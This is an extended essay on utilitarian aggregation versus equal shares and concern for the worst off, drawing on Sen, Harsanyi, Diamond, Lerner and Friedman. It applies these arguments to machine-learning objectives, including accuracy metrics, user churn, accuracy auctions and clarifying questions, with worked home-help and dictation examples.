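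Sen limits the argument to people who are worse off and would also gain less from an extra unit, and many disabled people are not in that position. Suppose B can't wash or get out of bed without help, so B starts from a much lower level but benefits more from each hour. B's utility is now 6 times the square root of the hours, minus 10. With 5 hours each, B's utility is 3.42 and A's is 8.94, so B is even worse off than before. But maximizing the sum now gives B about 6.9 hours and A about 3.1. Whether maximizing the sum helps or harms B therefore depends on how B's disability affects the gain from each hour, and the service doesn't know that.

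Sen's argument also works only if utility describes how well people are actually doing. Anyone can avoid his conclusion by giving B's hours a higher "utility" because they matter more morally, but then the numbers already contain the judgement about fairness that the sum was supposed to supply. The argument requires only that being badly off count for something alongside the size of the gain, because the utilitarian sum gives it no weight. Sen doesn't claim that the worse-off person must always get priority.

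Utilitarians reply that the sum treats people equally because it gives equal weight to equal interests. John Harsanyi, an economist whom Sen quotes, argued that only utilitarianism avoids unfair discrimination between people whose needs are equally urgent. This reply is serious if urgency means how much a person could gain. If it means how badly someone's life is going, B's need is more urgent, and the sum doesn't reflect it. The dispute is partly about which meaning of need to use, and knowing everyone's utilities exactly wouldn't settle it.

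### A correct total from two wrong entries

The service lacks the true functions, so it uses the midpoint, 3 times the square root of the hours, for both users. The table compares its calculation with the users' true utilities, and with the result if the service corrects the functions but still adds up the utilities.

| | Hours for A and B | A's utility | B's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
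| What the service calculates | 5 and 5 | 6.71 | 6.71 | 13.42 |
| What the same plan does | 5 and 5 | 8.94 | 4.47 | 13.42 |
| Best total with the correct functions | 8 and 2 | 11.31 | 2.83 | 14.14 |

The service reports the correct total even though both entries are wrong, and its figures don't show the gap of 4.47 between the users. The errors cancel for any number of users whenever everyone gets the same number of hours and the assumed function is the average of the true ones. A welfare function that accounts for inequality wouldn't reveal the gap either, because its inputs would be 6.71 for both users.

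The mistake protects B, because a service that discovers the correct functions and still maximises the sum will take 3 hours away from B. Better measurement makes the total larger but the division less equal. The two failures can therefore partly offset each other, and fixing only the measurements may hurt the person whose need the service had overlooked.

To notice the missing gap, an audit would have to record how A and B are actually living after the visits, on a scale that means the same thing for both, and keep each user's figure instead of only the total. In a service with thousands of users, the auditor would also need to know who has a disability, because an unlabelled list of scores shows that some people are doing badly but not which people.

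These records would show that B is worse off, but not what another hour would do for B. Sen notes that a person's level of utility can be a matter of observation, while marginal utility always involves a comparison with something that didn't happen. The service could learn about it by varying the hours. If it gave A 8 hours and B 2, its formula would predict a total of 12.73, but the true total would be 14.14. In this model, with n users and an assumed multiplier equal to the average of the true ones,

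true total − assumed total = n × covariance of the true multipliers and the square roots of the hours,

where covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. If everybody gets the same hours, the covariance is zero and the total reveals nothing.

Few evaluations go this far. In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) explain that measuring welfare requires representative data about users, which is hard to get. It also requires either control over the decisions or a way to estimate the effects other decisions would have had. They say most research settles for real data combined with simulated behaviour.

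### Average accuracy as a sum of utilities

Many developers maximise a utilitarian sum without thinking of it as one. They train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to be right about as many people as possible. Rosenfeld and Xu write social welfare as the average over the population of

w × u,

where u is a person's utility and w is a weight that the planner chooses. If every weight is 1, and u is 1 when the prediction about a person is right and 0 when it is wrong, this average is simply the classifier's accuracy. Average loss, which measures how bad the errors are, works the same way with the sign reversed. An accuracy target therefore assumes that a correct prediction is worth the same to everybody and that it doesn't matter who gets the wrong ones.

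Suppose 1,000 people use a dictation program, 900 with a common accent and 100 with a rarer one, and the program works for 950 of them. The same 95% accuracy could mean that it fails for 45 people with the common accent and 5 with the rarer one, which is 5% of each group, or that it fails for 10 people with the common accent and 40 with the rarer one, which is about 1% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller.

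The assumption of equal value can be just as misleading. A mistake that annoys someone dictating a shopping list may lose a day's work for someone who can't type. Rosenfeld and Xu give the example of a school that trains a model to pick students who would pass a graduation exam only with extra help. Maximising accuracy maximises the number of successes, regardless of how much each student benefits from passing. They suggest weighting each correct prediction by its value to the person concerned, though they warn that people may exaggerate that value to get better service. The result is still a sum, so it corrects the individual utilities but doesn't account for how they are distributed.

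Accuracy can still be a reasonable target when an error is about equally bad for everyone and errors are spread fairly evenly across users, as they might be with a spam filter. The assumptions do little harm in such cases. But a developer has to check both conditions, and the accuracy figure doesn't show whether either holds.

### When badly served users leave

The examples so far have a fixed set of users. In many online services, people who get poor results stop using the service, and the developer then retrains the software on data from those who stayed. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, worked out what this can do to a minority group. In their model, the expected size of each group changes from one round to the next by the rule

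next round's users = this round's users × share who stay + newcomers,

and the share who stay falls as the group's average loss rises.

One of their examples can be worked out by hand. The software has to choose a single number for everybody. One group needs 1, the other needs −1, and each person's loss is the squared distance from the number they need. The average loss is lowest when the software chooses the average of what its current users need. If the groups are the same size, that average is 0 and everyone's loss is 1. The table also shows what happens if one group becomes larger.

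| Larger group's share of users | Number chosen | Larger group's loss | Smaller group's loss | Average loss of current users | Average loss if the groups had stayed equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 | 1.64 |

Hashimoto and colleagues assume that the share of users who stay is e^(−loss). At a 60–40 split, about 53% of the larger group stay but only 24% of the smaller one, so the developer has even less reason to suit the smaller group in the next version of the software. They prove that the equal split is unstable, so a small chance difference will grow. Meanwhile, the developer's main figure keeps improving, but only because the people with the worst results drop out of the average.

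In a simulation with two groups of equal size, ordinary training served both well at first. In most runs, one group's accuracy dropped quickly after about 300 rounds, and by round 500 that group supplied almost none of the data. The researchers then trained the model to minimize the worst average loss over all populations that differ from the current one by a limited amount. This gives extra weight to people with high losses, so it can protect a minority even if the developer doesn't know who belongs to it. In the same simulation, it kept the minority's accuracy at about 80%.

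They also tested the remedy on an autocomplete program, using tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. A thousand participants retyped tweets with its help, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it. For the African-American English tweets, the remedy raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who would keep using the program from 70% to 85%, with a slight drop for the Standard American English tweets. This is weaker evidence than a live trial, because the researchers assigned tweets to participants regardless of the dialect they spoke and simulated the later rounds from the survey answers. The participants' comments also suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, so the training loss did not quite measure what users wanted.

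Hashimoto and colleagues considered their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, partly because the people it protects may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) also proves that when the loss counts only whether a prediction is right or wrong, minimising this kind of worst-case loss is essentially the same as minimising the average. The worst-case population is then largely made up of people the classifier gets wrong, so the only way to improve its result is to make fewer mistakes overall. A later survey, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), reports that better worst-case performance sometimes narrows the gaps between groups but doesn't guarantee it.

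Competition can help people whom a single service would neglect. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models several services that each retrain on their own users, while users move towards whichever service suits them best. Total loss never rises in this model, and groups tend to divide among the services, so a small group may end up with one that fits it. Yet the worst-served group's loss can be arbitrarily high even when the total is as low as possible, because a tiny group adds almost nothing to the total. In a simulation, adding more services lowered total loss but made some groups worse off.

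*Stay or Stray*, a more recent paper by Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), derives a threshold for when a single service will lose its minority users. If the majority's share of users is above the threshold, the recommendations push the niche group to leave while the majority stays. The threshold depends on how hard it is for the software to tell the groups apart, and if they are different enough, both stay. In one simulation the threshold was 35%, so one of two equal-sized groups left. The paper also examines about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform. Close to half of the users who mostly played niche music stopped using the service for at least 30 days, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. The difference fits the model, but niche listeners may have had other reasons to leave, and the logs alone can't show how many would have stayed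 for better recommendations.

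## The case for keeping the sum and measuring utility better

Utilitarians can accept all of these examples and still add up utilities. They would say that most of the examples show mistakes in measuring utility. An average that improves because badly served users have left omits people it should include, and an accuracy score that treats a garbled shopping list like a lost day's work assigns the wrong utilities. Their remedy is to count everyone, find out what each outcome is worth to them, and then add up those values.

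They also argue that if inequality harms people, a correct measure of their utility already includes the harm. Suppose A gets 8 hours of home help and B gets 2, and when B finds out, B feels humiliated and A feels guilty. Before counting those feelings, the 8–2 division produces only 0.73 more total utility than equal shares. If the feelings reduce A and B's combined utility by more than 0.73, and equal shares cause no such feelings, equal shares produce the higher total. Giving inequality extra weight would then count the same harm twice.

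This argument applies only where inequality affects people's lives. If B never finds out what A gets, there may be no harm to subtract from the sum, and a utilitarian then accepts that the 8–2 division is better. The main argument for accepting this conclusion comes from a theorem about risk.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The early utilitarians said little about why utility should be summed. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out that Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad effects on each individual without saying why, and that John Stuart Mill did little better. Harsanyi offered a justification in 1955.

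Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain Harsanyi's theorem in terms of prospects, which assign probabilities to possible outcomes. The first premise is that the ranking of prospects by how good they are for a given person obeys expected utility theory, meaning that each outcome has a utility and a prospect is worth the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. The second is that the ranking of prospects by how good they are overall obeys the same theory. The third, ex ante Pareto, connects the two rankings. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

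The utilities come from comparing certain outcomes with gambles. No help has a utility of 0, and ten hours of help has a utility of 1. If five hours for certain is exactly as good for A as a 71% chance of ten hours and a 29% chance of none, then five hours has a utility of 0.71 for A.

Now compare two ways of using a coin. With the shared toss, A and B both get five hours on heads and nothing on tails. With the split toss, A gets five hours and B nothing on heads, and the reverse on tails. Each user has a 50% chance of five hours either way, so neither toss is better for anyone, and by ex ante Pareto they are equally good overall. Write G(x, y) for how good it is overall that A gets x hours and B gets y, with G(0, 0) = 0. Since overall goodness also obeys expected utility theory,

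½G(5, 5) + ½G(0, 0) = ½G(5, 0) + ½G(0, 5), and therefore G(5, 5) = G(5, 0) + G(0, 5).

The value of helping both users is the value of helping A alone plus the value of helping B alone. When B gets nothing in any case, only A's prospects matter, so G(5, 0) is A's utility multiplied by a fixed weight. The same holds for B. The same steps work for any number of hours, which gives

G = (A's weight × A's utility) + (B's weight × B's utility).

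The proof assumes that any outcome for A can occur with any outcome for B. A service with ten hours can't arrange all these combinations, but Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think the assumption is harmless, because a moral theory may consider cases that are merely possible. A more serious restriction, which Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain, is that the theorem holds for risk, where the probabilities are given, but does not extend to uncertainty, where people may disagree about them.

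The weights don't have to be equal. To get a plain sum, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, by which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Applying this principle requires comparing levels between people, and the theorem doesn't show how to do that. On the 0-to-1 scales, five hours is worth 0.71 to both A and B, although A actually gains twice as much. Only the weights can account for that difference, which the service would still have to discover.

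Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself will object to the step with the coins, because the split toss always leaves either A or B with nothing, while the shared toss always leaves them equal. Greaves notes that this is a principled reason to reject ex ante Pareto. The utilitarian can reply that neither user has a reason to prefer the shared toss, so it is hard to say for whom the split toss is worse. This reply is strong before the coin lands, but the service already knows that the split toss will leave someone without help, even though it doesn't know whom. Some philosophers therefore apply the Pareto principle only to outcomes that are already certain.

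### Fair chances

The economist Peter Diamond raised a different objection in 1967. Suppose the service has one indivisible visit and two users, A and B, who would gain equally from it. It can give the visit to A outright or toss a coin. The total is the same either way, so a utilitarian has no reason to prefer the coin. Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives B a fair chance.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk trace the dispute to independence, an axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if one prospect is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. So if a visit for A and a visit for B are equally good, a coin flip between them can't be better than either. Diamond accepted this for one person's choices but not for choices between people.

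A utilitarian can answer that the description of the outcomes is incomplete. If being passed over without a chance is bad for B, then B's utility is lower when A gets the visit outright, and the coin toss has the higher sum after all. This defends the theorem, but the designer now has to put a number on unfair treatment. The utilitarian can also use the coin to break ties, which leaves a disagreement only where the gains differ. If the visit would do A 10 units of good and B 9, maximising the sum means that A gets it every time, while someone who values fair chances might accept a slightly smaller expected total so that B sometimes gets it.

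### Whether the theorem's utilities measure welfare

Sen grants the premises of Harsanyi's theorem but questions what follows from them. The theorem's utilities represent which gambles are good for a person, but they need not measure how well off that person is. In *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark illustrate this by supposing that each person's welfare is the cube of their utility in the theorem, so that Harsanyi's sum of utilities is a sum of the cube roots of welfare.

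For example, suppose one outcome gives two people welfare of 27 and 1, and another gives each of them 8. Total welfare is 28 in the first outcome and 16 in the second. Harsanyi's total adds the cube roots, which are 3 and 1 in the first and 2 and 2 in the second, so it is 4 for both. All his premises hold, yet the rule treats the two outcomes as equally good even though the second has much less total welfare. This rule is a form of prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is.

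As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, the theorem links risk and inequality. Utilitarianism follows if the right attitude to risks with one's own well-being is neutral, but if caution is right, the worse off should get some priority. To reach utilitarianism, Harsanyi needs the further claim that one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when it has more expected well-being. Under that claim, a coin toss that will either double someone's well-being or wipe it out is as good for them as keeping what they have. Few people would find this plausible. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention an indirect defence, which is that the other premises force everyone to have the same attitude to risk, and neutrality is the least arbitrary one to share. Avoiding arbitrariness seems a rather weak reason to accept that the coin toss is as good.

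Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" didn't refer to any one quantity before decision theory, so there was no separate scale of welfare that he overlooked. She compares it to calling one box "twice the size" of another, which could mean twice the height or twice the volume. Harsanyi was free to choose the scale that comes from gambles and then ask whether utilitarianism is true on that scale. Specialists remain divided. Fleurbaey and colleagues report that Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark found no support for utilitarianism in their own extensions of the theorem, while d'Aspremont and Mongin think the theorem's utilities are the right ones to compare.

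If Greaves is right, the theorem justifies adding numbers that come from gambles, but a designer who gets numbers another way must show that they can be added too. Health economists sometimes ask how many years in a given state are as good as one healthy year. Others ask how many people in one state would have to benefit to match a benefit to people in another, but Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that this method already assumes that benefits add up. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* uses just perceivable increments of happiness to defend comparisons between people. If each increment counts the same for everyone, a more sensitive person gains more from the same help. These methods could give different figures for B's sixth hour, so a designer who wants to measure utility better must first decide which quantity to measure.

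### Auctions for accurate predictions

Once the designers have chosen a scale, they still have to find out how much each user would benefit, and the users who know this may have a reason to exaggerate. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld, 2026) proposes a way to give users an incentive to report truthfully when the benefit is an accurate prediction, such as a diagnosis or career advice.

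In their model, user i gains a private value vᵢ if the prediction is correct and nothing if it is wrong. Ordinary training treats every value as 1. To maximise the sum of utilities, the designer would instead choose the classifier that minimises

(v₁e₁ + v₂e₂ + … + vₘeₘ) / m,

where m is the number of users in the training data and eᵢ is 1 if the prediction for user i is wrong and 0 if it is right. In practice, the program minimises a smoother version of this loss plus a penalty for overfitting.

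No classifier is right about everybody, so users compete for accuracy. A user who reports a higher value increases the weight of their own case and may get a correct prediction while someone else gets a wrong one as a result. If users lose nothing by reporting a high value, everyone will report the maximum. The weights will then be equal, and the designer will be maximising ordinary accuracy again.

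The auction depends on monotonicity, which means that raising a user's bid, with the other bids fixed, never turns a correct prediction for that user into a wrong one. For any given classifier, the total loss is linear in user i's bid, with a slope equal to the classifier's loss on user i. Training picks the classifier with the lowest total loss. As the bid grows, total loss rises faster for classifiers with a larger loss on user i, so training can only move to classifiers with the same or a smaller loss on that user.

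Each user therefore has a critical bid, the smallest bid that secures a correct prediction. Users who get a correct prediction pay their critical bid, and everyone else pays nothing. Suppose a user's critical bid is 6. If a correct prediction is worth 10 to them, bidding 10 leaves them 4 ahead, and bidding 100 would change neither the prediction nor the price. If it is worth only 4, bidding 4 gets them a wrong prediction and they pay nothing, while bidding 7 would get them a correct one at a loss of 2. Exaggerating never helps, because a user's bid affects whether they get a correct prediction but not the price of one.

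Only users in the training data pay. Later users get the finished classifier free, provided it performs as well on them. Sadi and colleagues also prove that for a common family of linear classifiers, the expected total payment stays below a fixed limit however large the training data. A user pays only if removing their case would change their own prediction from right to wrong, which can happen only in a narrow band next to the boundary between the two predictions. Doubling the number of users roughly doubles how many are in a band of a given width, but it also halves the band's width, because each case has half as much influence. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar cases, total payments instead grow in proportion to the number of users if the labels in some region are noisy.

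Sadi and colleagues tested the idea on a public dataset for predicting income, with simulated values. When the values depended on people's weekly working hours, training on them raised total welfare by up to 5% with little loss of accuracy. When the values depended on the correct answer, so that one class gained more from being classified correctly, welfare rose by up to 23% and accuracy fell by 21%. At most 20 people had to pay. The high-value class got more correct predictions, while the low-value class got fewer. If people have low values because a disability limits what they can do with a correct prediction, the auction reproduces the outcome that Sen objected to, even if everyone bids honestly.

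### Bids from rich and poor users

Bids in money measure users' benefits on the same scale only if an extra dollar is worth the same to every bidder. Suppose a correct prediction would give a poor user 20 units of benefit and a rich user 5, and that an extra dollar is worth 1 unit to the poor user and 0.1 to the rich one. The poor user should then bid up to $20 and the rich user up to $50. Both bids are truthful, but the training gives the rich user two and a half times as much weight as the poor user, even though the rich user would benefit only a quarter as much.

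The poor user may not even have $20. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that some people may lack the money to bid their true value, and that who pays may correlate with membership of a social group. They suggest replacing money with another form of payment, such as deliberately worse service. That removes the need for cash, but worse service may also hurt some users more than others. They also suggest subsidising the payments. A full refund of each user's own payment would restore the incentive to exaggerate, so a subsidy would have to work some other way.

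The auction also assumes that users know what a correct prediction is worth to them, even though the designer doesn't. It doesn't help someone who has never had home care and can't tell what an hour of it would do. Even people who know what a prediction is worth to them may not bid that amount. Sadi and colleagues cite experiments in which people failed to bid truthfully although they knew that doing so was their best strategy. The method seems best suited to users of similar wealth who have experience with the service, such as small firms buying demand forecasts. For a public benefit aimed at poor people, a money bid is a bad measure of need, whether need means being badly off or being able to benefit, because people with either kind of need may bid low.

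### When an AI tool should ask

A conversational AI tool has a cheaper way to learn what someone wants, which is to ask. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model when this is worth the user's time. A user has n yes-or-no preferences about the result, for instance about the activities on a trip. The tool asks about k of them and guesses the rest. If it guesses B of them wrong, the user's utility is

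n − k − B,

so each question costs as much as one correct guess is worth. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite typical tastes, and each user departs from the group's pattern on any given preference with probability p. The tool knows these proportions but not which group a user belongs to.

Asking questions can help users in the minority, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose there are ten preferences, 90% of users belong to the majority group, and each preference has a 10% chance (p) of differing from what is typical for the user's group. A tool that asks nothing will guess the majority's tastes for everyone. Asking one question wouldn't improve the guess, because an answer atypical of the majority makes the two groups only equally likely. Two such answers make it 90% likely that the user belongs to the minority.

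| | Majority user's expected utility | Minority user's expected utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| Two questions | 7.1 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

Asking two questions raises each minority user's utility by about 5 units and lowers each majority user's by about 1.9. There are nine majority users for each minority user, so total utility is higher when no questions are asked. Park and colleagues prove that this can happen at every noise level, and conclude that maximising expected utility systematically underserves users with unusual preferences. This is a problem for anyone hoping to fix the sum by collecting more information, because the sum also determines whose needs are worth finding out.

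Park and colleagues then give more weight to users with low utility. As that weight grows, the best number of questions in their model can rise at first but eventually falls, and under maximin it is zero. If there is any noise, the tool's remaining guesses will all be wrong for some possible user, whose utility is zero however many questions the tool asks.

The result depends on how much utility each question takes from the user. Park and colleagues also used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each person's top two as liked, and subtracted 0.3 from a user's utility for each question. The plain sum of utilities was highest with four questions. The best number rose to nine with strong aversion to inequality, and to all ten with still stronger aversion. Asking all ten leaves everyone with a utility of 7, but would leave everyone with 0 if each question took away 1. So concern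 for the worst off favours asking more questions when each one takes away little utility, but the model subtracts the same amount for every user. Someone who is ill, or who reads with difficulty, may find ten questions a heavy burden.

Diamond's objection applies here too. Park and colleagues score what each user ends up with, so choosing at random between two answers never scores higher than always giving the single best one, even if it would give users with unusual tastes a chance of getting an answer that suits them.

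### Applying the weights after training

Designers who have the right utilities can still lose some of the benefit by applying them at the wrong stage. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) considered a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, and assumed that missing a case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The usual approach, which the accuracy auction shares, is to put such weights into the loss that the program minimises during training. The alternative is to train the program without the weights to estimate how likely pneumonia is, then apply the weights to its estimates.

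The researchers trained the program five times each way and measured both versions by the weighted loss, where lower is better. Training on the weights gave an average loss of 0.805. Applying them afterwards gave 0.749, about 7% lower, even though that version had never trained on the weighted loss. Applying the weights afterwards also lowered the loss for three other chest conditions, by 1% to 6%, and for two sets of everyday images, by 15% and 27%. The benefit to the decisions was smaller. On a score for correct classifications that also used the 99-to-1 weights, pneumonia detection improved from 0.292 to 0.309, while two of the other chest conditions showed no average difference.

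Autor and colleagues explain this by separating two things that training rewards: learning to tell the cases apart, and choosing what to report. Suppose the program has learned that a patient's chance of pneumonia is q. With a weight of 99, the report that minimises its loss is

99q / (99q + 1 − q).

The best report is about 92% if q is 10% and 99% if q is 50%. The weights give the program the right incentive for choosing at a given q, but little incentive in training to learn to tell a 10% risk from a 50% risk, because that difference, though medically large, hardly changes the report.

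A rival explanation from statistics is that unweighted estimates are often more precise. If that were the whole explanation, a program trained without weights would do better even if nobody corrected its output. Autor and colleagues checked this and found that the uncorrected program did significantly worse than the one trained with weights. The weights are therefore needed, but they work better when used to correct the output after training. The researchers allow that weighted training might still be best where the early learning is very easy, and their tests cover only image recognition.

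Their remedy doesn't transfer directly to accuracy auctions. If a correct prediction is worth vᵢ to a user whatever the answer is, the best guess for that user is the more likely answer, however large vᵢ is. So vᵢ matters only during training, when users compete for the classifier's limited accuracy. In the pneumonia case, one kind of error is more harmful than the other, so the weights can change the decision for a single patient.

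With two possible diagnoses, a hospital can apply a weight of 99 after training by flagging every patient whose estimated risk is above 1%. If it later learns that a missed case is only 49 times as bad as a false alarm, it can raise the threshold to 2% without retraining the program.

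## The case for equal shares when needs are unknown

A service may have to hand out its hours before it has the time, money or honest answers it needs to measure utility better. If the home-help service knows nothing that distinguishes A from B, equal shares seem the obvious choice, but a utilitarian needs a reason to choose them, since the division with the largest total was 8 hours for A and 2 for B. The economist Abba Lerner offered one in *The Economics of Control* (1944), arguing that planners who don't know who gains most should divide equally, however much people differ.

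### Lerner's theorem

Lerner was writing about incomes, but the argument applies to anything divisible. A planner has a fixed total Y to divide among n people. The people have utility functions U₁ to Uₙ, one each, but the planner doesn't know who has which and treats every way of matching functions to people as equally likely. Each function has diminishing returns, utilities can be added, and each person's utility depends only on that person's own share. On these assumptions, no division has a higher expected total utility than the equal one.

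The proof is short. As far as the planner knows, any given person has a 1/n chance of having each function, so the expected utility of giving that person y is

V(y) = (U₁(y) + U₂(y) + … + Uₙ(y)) / n,

which is the same for everyone. The expected total is V(y₁) + V(y₂) + … + V(yₙ). An average of curves that flatten out also flattens out, so V has diminishing returns too. If one person has more than another, moving a little from the first to the second therefore adds at least as much expected utility as it takes away. The planner can keep making such moves until everyone has Y/n, and none of them lowers the expected total.

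Dalton had to assume that the same income does everyone the same good, but Lerner allows that people differ and assumes only that the planner can't tell who would benefit more.

Suppose the home-help service knows that one user's multiplier is 4 and the other's is 2, but not which is which. Each user's expected multiplier is 3, so if the first user gets x hours, the expected total is

3√x + 3√(10 − x).

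The expected total benefit is highest when each user gets 5 hours, where it equals 13.42. If the service guesses and gives one user 8 hours and the other 2, the total is 14.14 if the guess is right and 11.31 if it is wrong, or 12.73 on average. Compared with equal shares, a right guess adds 0.73 to the total and a wrong guess reduces it by 2.10.

Under the wrong guess, however, the user with the multiplier of 2 gets 8 hours and the other gets 2, and both end up with a utility of 5.66. Equal hours would leave the first user with 4.47 and the other with 8.94. Lerner's theorem supports equal hours because they give the largest expected total utility, and it gives no weight to how equally well off the users end up.

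### Partial knowledge

Most services know something about their users. If an old assessment makes it 75% likely that the first user has the multiplier of 4, the expected multipliers are 3.5 and 2.5. With square-root utilities, the best shares are proportional to the squares of these numbers, so the first user gets about 6.6 hours and the second about 3.4. The table shows how the best division changes with the strength of the evidence. Equal shares have an expected total of 13.42 in every row.

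| Chance that the first user has the 4 | Best division | Expected total from the best division | Expected total from 8 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 and 5.0 | 13.42 | 12.73 |
| 60% | 5.7 and 4.3 | 13.45 | 13.01 |
| 75% | 6.6 and 3.4 | 13.60 | 13.44 |
| 90% | 7.5 and 2.5 | 13.89 | 13.86 |
| 100% | 8.0 and 2.0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Partial knowledge of needs justifies moving only part of the way from equal shares. A program that treated the likelier case as certain would choose 8 and 2 in every row below the first, and would do worse than equal shares unless that case was at least 74% likely. Even when one case is 75% likely, the best split raises the expected total by only 0.19, or a little over 1%, compared with equal shares.

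Assessing users' needs before dividing the hours can raise the total, but only slightly. With H hours to divide and every user's multiplier known, the best possible total is √(20H). For H = 9 this is 13.42, the same total that equal shares achieve with all 10 hours. Even a perfect assessment therefore raises the total only if it takes less than one of the 10 hours.

### Friedman's objection

Milton Friedman (1947), in *Lerner on the Economics of Control*, thought that Lerner's appeal to "equal ignorance" wasn't rigorous, but that a small change would repair the argument. He replaced the assumption of equal odds with the assumption that when incomes are unequal, they are statistically unrelated to people's capacity to enjoy them. If the population is sorted into classes of people with identical utility functions, every class then has the same average income. Within a class, equal incomes produce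 the largest total utility, because everyone has the same utility function and extra income brings diminishing returns. Since the average is the same in every class, equal incomes within each class mean equal incomes for all.

For the home-help service, Friedman's assumption means that the covariance between users' multipliers and the square roots of their hours is zero. The total is then n times the average multiplier times the average square root of the hours, and the average square root is highest when everyone gets the same hours. The practical advantage of this version is that someone could in principle investigate whether hours are related to benefit, whereas "equally likely" describes only what the planner believes.

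After repairing the proof, Friedman attacked its purpose. He imagined that someone invents a way to measure people's capacity for satisfaction and finds a hundred Americans who are enormously efficient "pleasure machines". To maximise total satisfaction, each of them would need an income ten thousand times that of the next most efficient person. Friedman asked whether Lerner would accept that. He argued that Lerner could hardly reply that such measurements are impossible, because talk of differing capacities is meaningless unless measuring them is at least conceivable. He concluded that the analysis discredits total satisfaction as a goal and suggests that equality is the more fundamental goal.

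A utilitarian can accept the consequence, because equal shares were the right policy for a planner who didn't know people's needs, and it is consistent to change a policy when the facts become known. But many people who like Lerner's conclusion would resist a change that takes 3 of B's 5 hours. Anyone who thinks B should still get 5 must have favored equal shares for some reason other than the planner's ignorance.

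Page (1979), in *Utilitarian Arguments for Equality*, gives a more practical reason not to abandon equal shares too quickly. Some classical utilitarians defended the incomes of the rich by claiming, with little evidence, that the rich had a finer capacity for enjoyment, and a rule that rewards sensitivity encourages people to fake it. Page therefore recommends presuming that everyone gets the same utility from income unless there is strong evidence otherwise. He makes an exception for physical handicaps, which he would compensate with extra income. Maximizing total utility doesn't justify that exception when, as in B's case, the disability makes each hour do less good. Page recognizes this difficulty and suggests that people who didn't know who they would be might give up some expected utility to avoid the risk of being utterly miserable. That preference is reasonable, but acting on it means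 no longer simply maximizing the sum.

### Ignorance without equal odds

The assumption that every matching is equally likely has attracted the most criticism. The economist I. M. D. Little wrote in 1950, "From complete ignorance nothing but complete ignorance can follow." If the service has no information about which user has the 4, a probability of 50% is no better justified than 30%.

By the early 1970s, economists were also arguing over whether anyone had properly proved the theorem. William Breit and William Culbertson had rejected Lerner's proof, and he had rejected theirs. In *Distributional Equality and Aggregate Utility*, McManus, Walton and colleagues (1972) set out to provide a sound proof and found that the case for equal division didn't depend on equal odds.

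Sen (1973) generalized the argument in *On Ignorance and Equal Distribution*. His first theorem keeps the equal odds but drops the requirement that the score be a sum. The result holds for any welfare function that is symmetric between people, rises with their utilities and is concave, which here means that it doesn't favour inequality. The proof uses the fact that equal shares are the average of any division and its rearrangements. For example, (5, 5) is the average of (8, 2) and (2, 8). With a concave function, the score of an average is at least the average of the scores.

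Sen's second theorem uses no probabilities. The planner finds the worst possible matching for each division and picks the division whose worst case is best. Equal shares score the same under every matching, and that score is at least the average score of any other division across its matchings. Since a division's average can't be below its worst case, no other division has a better worst case than equal shares. In the home-help example, the worst case is 13.42 for equal shares and 11.31 for 8 and 2. This maximin rule applies to the planner's uncertainty, so it protects the total against an unfavorable matching rather than giving priority to the worst-off user.

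Planning for the worst case can be absurdly cautious. Stewart (2021), in *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity*, adapts an old example with 100 possible states of the world. One option is worth a ten-millionth of a unit in the first state and 10⁶⁰ units in each of the other 99, while the other is worth a millionth of a unit in every state. The maximin rule requires choosing the second option because its worst outcome is better.

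Stewart looks for a better account of ignorance, in which a planner who knows nothing doesn't settle on one probability but keeps every probability from 0 to 1 in play. Each division then has a range of expected totals. Equal shares give 13.42 whatever the probability, while 8 and 2 gives anything from 11.31 to 14.14. What the planner should do depends on how to choose between ranges, and the candidate rules disagree:

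- A cautious rule compares the lowest expected totals and picks equal shares.
- An optimistic rule compares the highest, and picks 8 and 2 or 2 and 8.
- A permissive rule, called E-admissibility, allows any division that is best under at least one probability. As the table above suggests, this allows everything between 2 and 8 and 8 and 2.

The cautious rule selects equal shares from the divisions that the permissive rule allows. Stewart proves that every rule he considers except the optimistic one allows equal shares, but most of the rules also allow other divisions, some of them extreme. In his example, two people divide $100. One gets a unit of utility from every dollar, and the other's utility is the square root of the dollars. The permissive rule allows the planner to give one person $99.75 and the other 25 cents, which produces a total utility of 100.25 if the planner has picked the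 right person for the larger share and about 10.24 otherwise, compared with 57.07 for equal shares.

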